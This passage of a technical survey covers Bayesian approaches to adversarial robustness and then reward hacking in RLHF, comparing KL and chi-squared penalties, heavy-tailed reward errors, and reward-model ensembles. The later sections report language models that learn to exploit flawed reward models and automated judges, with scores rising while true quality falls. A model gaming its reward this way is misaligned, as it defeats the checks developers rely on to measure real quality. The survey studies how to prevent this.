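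The method has worked only on small networks. Wicker and colleagues verified properties of a collision-avoidance network with about 5,000 parameters in under a second. For a traffic-sign network with 471,000 parameters, they combined certification with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs. GPT-2, the language model trained with IVON, is about 1,600 times as large as the traffic-sign network. The radius of 2/255 is a quarter of the one Feng and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

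Large networks are harder to verify because the intervals widen with each layer, and a posterior over many weights needs wide intervals from the start. For a single box to hold half the probability of 5,000 independent normal weights, each interval must extend 3.8 standard deviations on either side of the mean. With 471,000 weights, it must extend 4.8. The bounds can become too loose to prove robustness even when the network is robust.

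### Building the attack into the loss

The Rule of Three can protect against altered inputs if the loss describes them. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, keep the KL divergence and replace each negative log likelihood with its worst value over nearby inputs:

ℓ_r(θ, (x, y)) = max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of −log p(y | x′, θ)

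For linear regression with noise variance σ², the maximum has an exact formula. Moving x by r along the direction of θ changes the prediction by r‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the vector of slopes. The worst-case loss is therefore, up to a constant,

(|y − θ·x| + r‖θ‖)² / (2σ²)

The second term penalises large slopes, because they magnify any change to the input. Sabanayagam and colleagues put this loss into the formula for a Gibbs posterior and call the result the robust posterior.

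The protection reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. In the simulated regression with slopes −1 and 2, the robust posterior with r = 0.5 concentrates on slopes of about −0.75 and 1.51 in large samples. The expected squared error under the worst attack of that size falls from 4.03 to 3.55, but the error on unaltered inputs rises from 1.00 to 1.30. If r exceeds about 1.14, the best slopes are both zero, so the model's predictions don't depend on the inputs.

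Sabanayagam and colleagues also derived PAC-Bayes bounds on the new posterior's average loss, with and without an attack. The attack's radius can differ from the one used in training. They report that the bounds were non-trivial in experiments and that the posterior was more robust than the ordinary Bayesian posterior. But the bounds assume that the outcomes come from a linear model with normal noise, so they don't apply when the model is false. They also apply only to the average loss over inputs, whereas Wicker and colleagues' certificates cover each input separately.

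For a neural network, the worst-case loss generally has no formula. Training can use projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for inputs with high loss, but the search may miss the worst one and so underestimate the worst-case loss. Feng and colleagues note that this kind of adversarial training is nevertheless the only defence that has held up against attacks of the usual strength.

*Distributionally robust posteriors with integral probability metrics* describes a broader adversary, who may replace the whole training distribution with any other within a fixed distance, called the budget. Under the Wasserstein distance, the allowed replacements include every data set in which no input has moved by more than the budget. The exact worst-case loss is hard to compute. An easier upper limit is the ordinary average loss plus the budget multiplied by the loss's steepest slope with respect to the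 data.

### A probability model of the attacker

Planning for the worst case can be too cautious if the attacker has limited knowledge or skill. *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) replaces the worst case with a probability distribution over the ways an attacker might alter a clean input, p(x′ | x, θ), called the adversarial channel. Arce and colleagues regard an attack as a severe form of misspecification, but argue that GVI and coarsening don't use what the analyst knows about how attacks work.

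They propose two defences. The first acts during training and replaces each likelihood with its average over the channel:

p_R(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) ∏ᵢ E[p(yᵢ | x′ᵢ, θ)]

To make training practical, they average the log likelihood instead, which gives a Gibbs posterior. If the channel always produces the worst input, the result is Sabanayagam and colleagues' posterior. If the analyst also assumes a flat prior and keeps only the most probable parameter value, the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training. Arce and colleagues report that their method was more robust and better calibrated than ordinary adversarial training. They also report that training on a distribution of attacks can protect against kinds of attack that weren't in it.

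The second defence works backwards from each suspicious input to the clean inputs that could have produced it, without changing how the model is trained. Suppose the training data contain an input at 0 with label A and one at 1 with label B, and the channel adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.3. An observed value of 0.6 is about three times as likely to have come from 1 as from 0, so the probability of B is 75 per cent. The defence requires the probability density of every possible alteration, which is rarely available for an attack that runs a search, like PGD. Arce and colleagues leave that case to future work.

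A channel also gives weaker protection than a worst-case loss if the analyst misjudges the attacker. A disastrous alteration with a probability of 0.001 under the channel hardly affects the average, but a real attacker may use it every time.

### What the analyst must decide in advance

Each approach protects against a different adversary, which the analyst has to specify before knowing what the attacker will do.

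| Approach | What the adversary changes | What limits the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Dual game | The loss of each parameter value | A cost set by the prior |
| Certification | One input to a trained network | A set around that input |
| Worst-case loss | Every training input | A distance r |
| Distributionally robust posterior | The distribution of the data | A distance between distributions |
| Adversarial channel | Inputs in training or in use | A probability for each alteration |

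A certificate's protection depends as much on how distance is measured as on how much distance it allows. For Wicker and colleagues' traffic-sign images, the certificate covers changing all 2,352 pixel values by 2/255, which moves the image by 0.38 in Euclidean distance. It doesn't cover changing a single value by 0.1, although that moves the image by only 0.1. It isn't obvious how to measure distance between texts, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewriting the whole sentence may preserve it.

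The analyst must also decide what the attacker knows and wants. A defence that keeps the predicted class correct may still let an attacker raise or lower the model's uncertainty. A defence is also harder to maintain if the attacker can study it. A small radius is a reasonable assumption when the attacker has to go unnoticed or can only disturb a sensor slightly, but an attacker who can submit any image has no reason to stay within 2/255 of an existing one.

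## Does the protection hold when a system is optimised against a flawed reward?

Companies often fine-tune language models to maximise a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, training makes the language model produce more answers of that kind. This is called reward hacking, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model.

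### Fine-tuning as a posterior over outputs

Developers usually subtract a penalty for the tuned model's KL divergence from the base model, which is the language model before this training. For a given prompt, let p₀(x) be the probability of output x under the base model, r(x) its reward and β the weight on the penalty. Training then looks for the distribution p that maximises

E_p[r(x)] − β KL(p ‖ p₀)

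Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the solution is

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp{r(x)/β}

This is a generalized posterior over outputs instead of parameters. The base model is the prior, the negative reward is the loss, and 1/β is the learning rate. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the same proof justifies variational inference.

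Without the KL penalty, the best distribution would put all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and observe that it would happen even with a perfect reward. The penalty prevents the collapse but doesn't correct the reward. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish a wrong target distribution from a failure to reach the target. A flawed reward makes the target wrong, so better training brings the model closer to the wrong distribution.

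### One flawed output in a million

Suppose β is 1 and the base model gives a flawed output a probability of one in a million. The reward model scores that output 20 and every other output 1. Under the KL penalty, training multiplies the odds on the flawed output by e¹⁹, or about 180 million, so the tuned model produces it 99.4 per cent of the time.

In the Rule of Three, the developer can change the divergence. One alternative is a χ² penalty, ½E_{p₀}[(p/p₀ − 1)²]. As long as the result is positive for every output, the solution is

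p(x)/p₀(x) = 1 + [r(x) − E_{p₀}(r)]/β

The probability now rises in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. The flawed output becomes 20 times as likely as before, but its probability is still only 0.002 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for other groups of outputs.

| Share of the base model's outputs | Extra reward | Share after tuning, KL | Share after tuning, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
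| One in a million | 19 | 99.4% | 0.002% |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 19 | Over 99.99% | 95% |
| 50% | 1 | 73% | 75% |

The last row shows that the χ² penalty allows ordinary improvements to common outputs about as much as the KL penalty does. It restrains rare outputs with very high scores, whether they are flawed or excellent. It gives little protection if the flaw is already common, as in the third row.

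Best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward, has a similar limit. It can make an output at most n times as likely, so with n = 64 the flawed output appears about 0.006 per cent of the time.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived an exact formula for what KL-penalised tuning does to true quality v(x):

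gain in true quality = Cov_{p₀}(v, p/p₀)

Quality therefore rises only if the outputs that become more likely tend to be better than average. They also showed that the shortfall from using a flawed reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. Developers can estimate the covariance from the base model's outputs before training, if they have a trustworthy measure of quality. But a sample of 10,000 outputs would miss the flawed output in the example 99 per cent of the time.

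### When the reward has heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when a KL penalty is enough to protect against a flawed reward. They write the reward as V + X, where V is true quality and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

If the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, then provably some tuned models have an arbitrarily high expected reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. For example, suppose the reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³ for large t. Raising the probability of a reward above 10,000 from 10⁻¹² to 0.001 adds at least 10 to the expected reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02. Raising the probability of a reward above a million to 0.00001 also adds at least 10, with a divergence of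 only 0.0003.

If the error causes the heavy tail and true quality is light-tailed, such a model is almost no better than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem shows that these models exist but doesn't show that training will find them. The generalized posterior doesn't exist in this case, because its normalising constant is infinite for every β.

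They proved that if the error X and the quality V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Independence is essential here, and an error that averages zero at every level of quality isn't enough. In their counterexample, quality is standard normal and the error has variance 4 when quality is between −1 and 1, but is zero otherwise. The highest rewards then come from mediocre outputs with lucky errors. If one keeps only outputs above a reward threshold and raises the threshold, average quality approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among outputs with noisy scores, better ones are still more likely to pass.)

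Kwa and colleagues then measured two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed for Pythia on random text and for Starling on 16,000 outputs from a chat model. Starling's rewards on random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but the best one was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the expected reward by only about 0.02.

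These measurements suggest that the errors were light-tailed, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. But Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising small reward models eventually reduces quality. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and quality are not independent.

A stronger attack later produced heavy-tailed rewards without altering the reward. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to exploit an 8-billion-parameter reward model, using a method that can find high-scoring nonsense. Under the KL penalty, the reward kept rising while a second reward model's score rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties with α = 2 and α = 4, both scores rose and levelled off.

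They saw the same pattern when they artificially made rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to a power of 6, 8 or 10. However, they used β = 1 for every penalty, and for α above 1, the version of the Rényi divergence they used is never smaller than the KL divergence. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the penalty being stronger rather than from its different form. The second reward model is also only a substitute for human judgement.

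Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting the Rényi divergence also limits how far the expected reward can rise. For α = 2, the rise is at most the reward's standard deviation under the base model multiplied by the square root of the usual χ² divergence, which is twice the penalty above. Moving 0.001 of the probability to rewards above 10,000 gives a KL divergence of 0.02 but a χ² penalty of about 500,000. The theorem rules out an unlimited increase in the score, but a limited increase can still come entirely from error in the reward.

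A developer could also cap the reward, which resembles using a robust loss. In the one-in-a-million example, a cap of 5 reduces the probability of the flawed output to 0.005 per cent under the ordinary KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can create a new error when extreme outcomes really matter. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would be penalised no more for a huge loss than for a large one.

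### What χ² regularisation guarantees

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) turned the χ² penalty into a practical algorithm, χPO. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β log(p/p₀) as the reward for an output, up to a constant for each prompt. χPO uses β[p/p₀ + log(p/p₀)] instead. This is a one-line code change and corresponds to adding the χ² and KL penalties.

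The guarantee depends on how well the base model covers the model that χPO is compared with. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by C = E_p[p/p₀], where a smaller value means better coverage. A model that always gives the same answer has C = 2 if the base model gives that answer half the time, and C = 1,000,000 if the base model gives it one time in a million. With n comparisons and a suitable β, χPO's expected reward is lower than that of any comparison model by at most order √(C/n), ignoring factors for the range of rewards and the number of candidate models. DPO's corresponding guarantee depends on the coverage of the worst-covered candidate model, even if nobody would want to use that model.

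The χ² divergence suits this problem because it determines how much a reward model's errors can grow after tuning. For any reward model,

E_p[|error|] ≤ √(C · E_{p₀}[error²])

In the one-in-a-million example, the mean squared error under the base model is 0.00036. Under the KL-tuned model, C is almost a million, so this inequality limits the average error to 18.9, which is also its actual value. Under the χ²-tuned model, C is close to 1 and the average error is at most 0.02.

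But χPO's guarantee assumes that the candidate models include the best one under the mixed penalty. Huang and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that the method can represent the true reward. The guarantee also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. The theorem therefore protects against having too few comparisons, but not against a false reward model. If no available reward is correct, the mean squared error has a floor that more data cannot remove. The inequality still limits the damage to √(C × floor), so the penalty remains useful if the floor is low and coverage is good.

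The bound also includes a large factor, at least R·e^(2R), where R is the range of rewards. When R is 5, that factor is about 110,000, and offsetting it takes more than ten billion comparisons. Huang and colleagues proved that without the Bradley–Terry assumption, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of the best model.

Their analysis assumes that the base model wrote the answers that people compared. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) removes this assumption, which matters because developers often use comparisons of other models' answers.

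Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a language model with a billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the tuned model's summaries to a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
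| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the best setting for each method, the difference is well within the standard errors. But χPO does much less harm when training goes on too long or the penalty is too weak. This is useful because a developer may not know which setting is safe, though the evidence comes from one task and one small model.

### Should uncertainty raise or lower a reward?

A developer can also account for uncertainty in the reward by training several reward models (an ensemble) or by computing a posterior over one model's parameters. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Bayesian reading of fine-tuning gives a surprising result in this case.

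Bayes' rule averages the likelihood over anything unknown. In this setting exp(r/β) plays the part of the likelihood, so averaging it over an uncertain reward gives an effective reward of

β log E[exp(r/β)]

If the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is μ + σ²/(2β). Uncertainty therefore makes an output more attractive, whereas protection requires it to make the output less attractive. For this reason, Hahami and colleagues also consider an adversary who can lower the reward, subject to a KL penalty. The effective reward is then −β log E[exp(−r/β)], or μ − σ²/(2β) in the normal case.

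The table compares several rules on the one-in-a-million output, with β = 1 and five reward models. In the first case, one model scores the output 20 and the other four score it 1. In the second, all five score it 20.

| Rule | Effective reward, one model fooled | Flawed output after tuning | Flawed output, all five fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging of exp(r) | 18.4 | 97.3% | 99.4% |
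| Mean | 4.8 | 0.004% | 99.4% |
| Adversary with a KL cost | 1.2 | 0.0001% | 99.4% |
| Minimum | 1 | 0.0001% | 99.4% |
| Mean minus half the variance | −31.3 | 0% | 99.4% |

The mean is the right choice for a developer who wants the highest expected reward, because the objective is linear in r. The Bayesian formula differs only because it treats the reward as a log likelihood, even though exp(r/β) is not the probability of any observed data.

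Hahami and colleagues recommend the last rule as a default because a small ensemble gives poor estimates of any feature of the reward's distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance has a typical relative error of about 71 per cent with five models. But the rule can lower the reward too much, and in this example it gives the output a much lower reward than any of the five models does.

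Other methods directly reduce the reward for unfamiliar outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each score before best-of-n selection. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model itself to be cautious. Language models optimised for this cautious reward did better without a KL penalty than with one, while those optimised for an ordinary reward did much better with the penalty. If that result holds more widely, a sufficiently cautious loss could replace the protection the divergence usually provides.

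### Errors that every reward model shares

The last column of the table shows the main weakness of all these rules. If every reward model makes the same mistake, the models don't disagree about it, so no way of combining them reveals it.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how often this happens in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes, by pretraining five models with different random seeds and fine-tuning each one five times. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but two models with different pretraining seeds often chose different answers. On two of the tasks, they disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 outputs was best.

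Ensembles of five reward models predicted quality better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Some forms of reward hacking still occurred. Language models tuned for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those tuned for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and those tuned for helpfulness overused stock formats. All the reward models for a task had learned from the same human data or labels, so using different random seeds couldn't remove errors that came from the data.

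*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result with different evaluators. Several language models judged another model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the judges' combined reward kept rising. The model had apparently found ways to get high scores from all the judges.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that tuning on an ensemble approaches the result of tuning on the true reward as the ensemble grows, if its members' errors are unbiased. The guarantee fails if the members share errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that some shared errors are harmless. If every member adds two points to every answer to a prompt, the ranking of those answers stays the same. A shared error does damage only if it favours some answers over others.

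Bayesian reward models have the same weakness. A common version computes a normal posterior over the last layer only, so it ignores uncertainty about the features earlier layers learned. The posterior also narrows as comparisons accumulate, even when the model is false. If raters consistently overrate confident-sounding answers, a million more comparisons will narrow the posterior around that mistaken preference and shrink the penalty for uncertainty.

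### Where the analogy with inference stops

As data accumulate, they outweigh the prior in a posterior over parameters, and the posterior concentrates on the parameter with the lowest average loss. More human comparisons can improve the reward model, but they don't weaken the base model's influence on the tuned model, because the developer sets that influence through β. The consistency theorem for GVI therefore gives no guarantee about the tuned model's outputs. If β approaches zero, the tuned model concentrates on the highest-scoring output, where the reward model may be most wrong.

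This also changes which part of the Rule of Three matters most. In the experiments with neural networks, a robust loss usually helped more than changing the divergence from the prior over weights. In fine-tuning, the divergence limits how far the model can move towards overrated outputs, so replacing the KL divergence can make a large difference even with the same reward.

The contamination bounds don't apply here either. When 5 per cent of the training data are bad, fitting the model doesn't change that share, but in the one-in-a-million example, optimisation raises the share of flawed outputs from 0.0001 per cent to 99.4 per cent. The reward model's average error on the base model's outputs is 0.00002, so a test on ordinary outputs would probably find nothing wrong. A robust loss could still help train the reward model when a few comparisons are wrong, but it would not remove an error that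 most raters share. Tuning could greatly magnify any small error that remained.

Some defences outside the Rule of Three change the path that training takes. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) steered training towards flat regions, where small changes to the language model's weights barely affect the objective. They derived a link between flatness and the reward model's accuracy. They also found that the method improved results judged by GPT and stopped the language model from exploiting an automated judge on mathematics tasks.

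Ordinary training can also miss a flaw in the reward by chance. A run that draws 100,000 outputs from the base model has only about a 10 per cent chance of including the one-in-a-million output. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that common training algorithms reached rewards well below the highest possible at a given KL divergence. A developer who closes that gap with a better optimiser but keeps the same flawed reward may therefore end up with a worse model.
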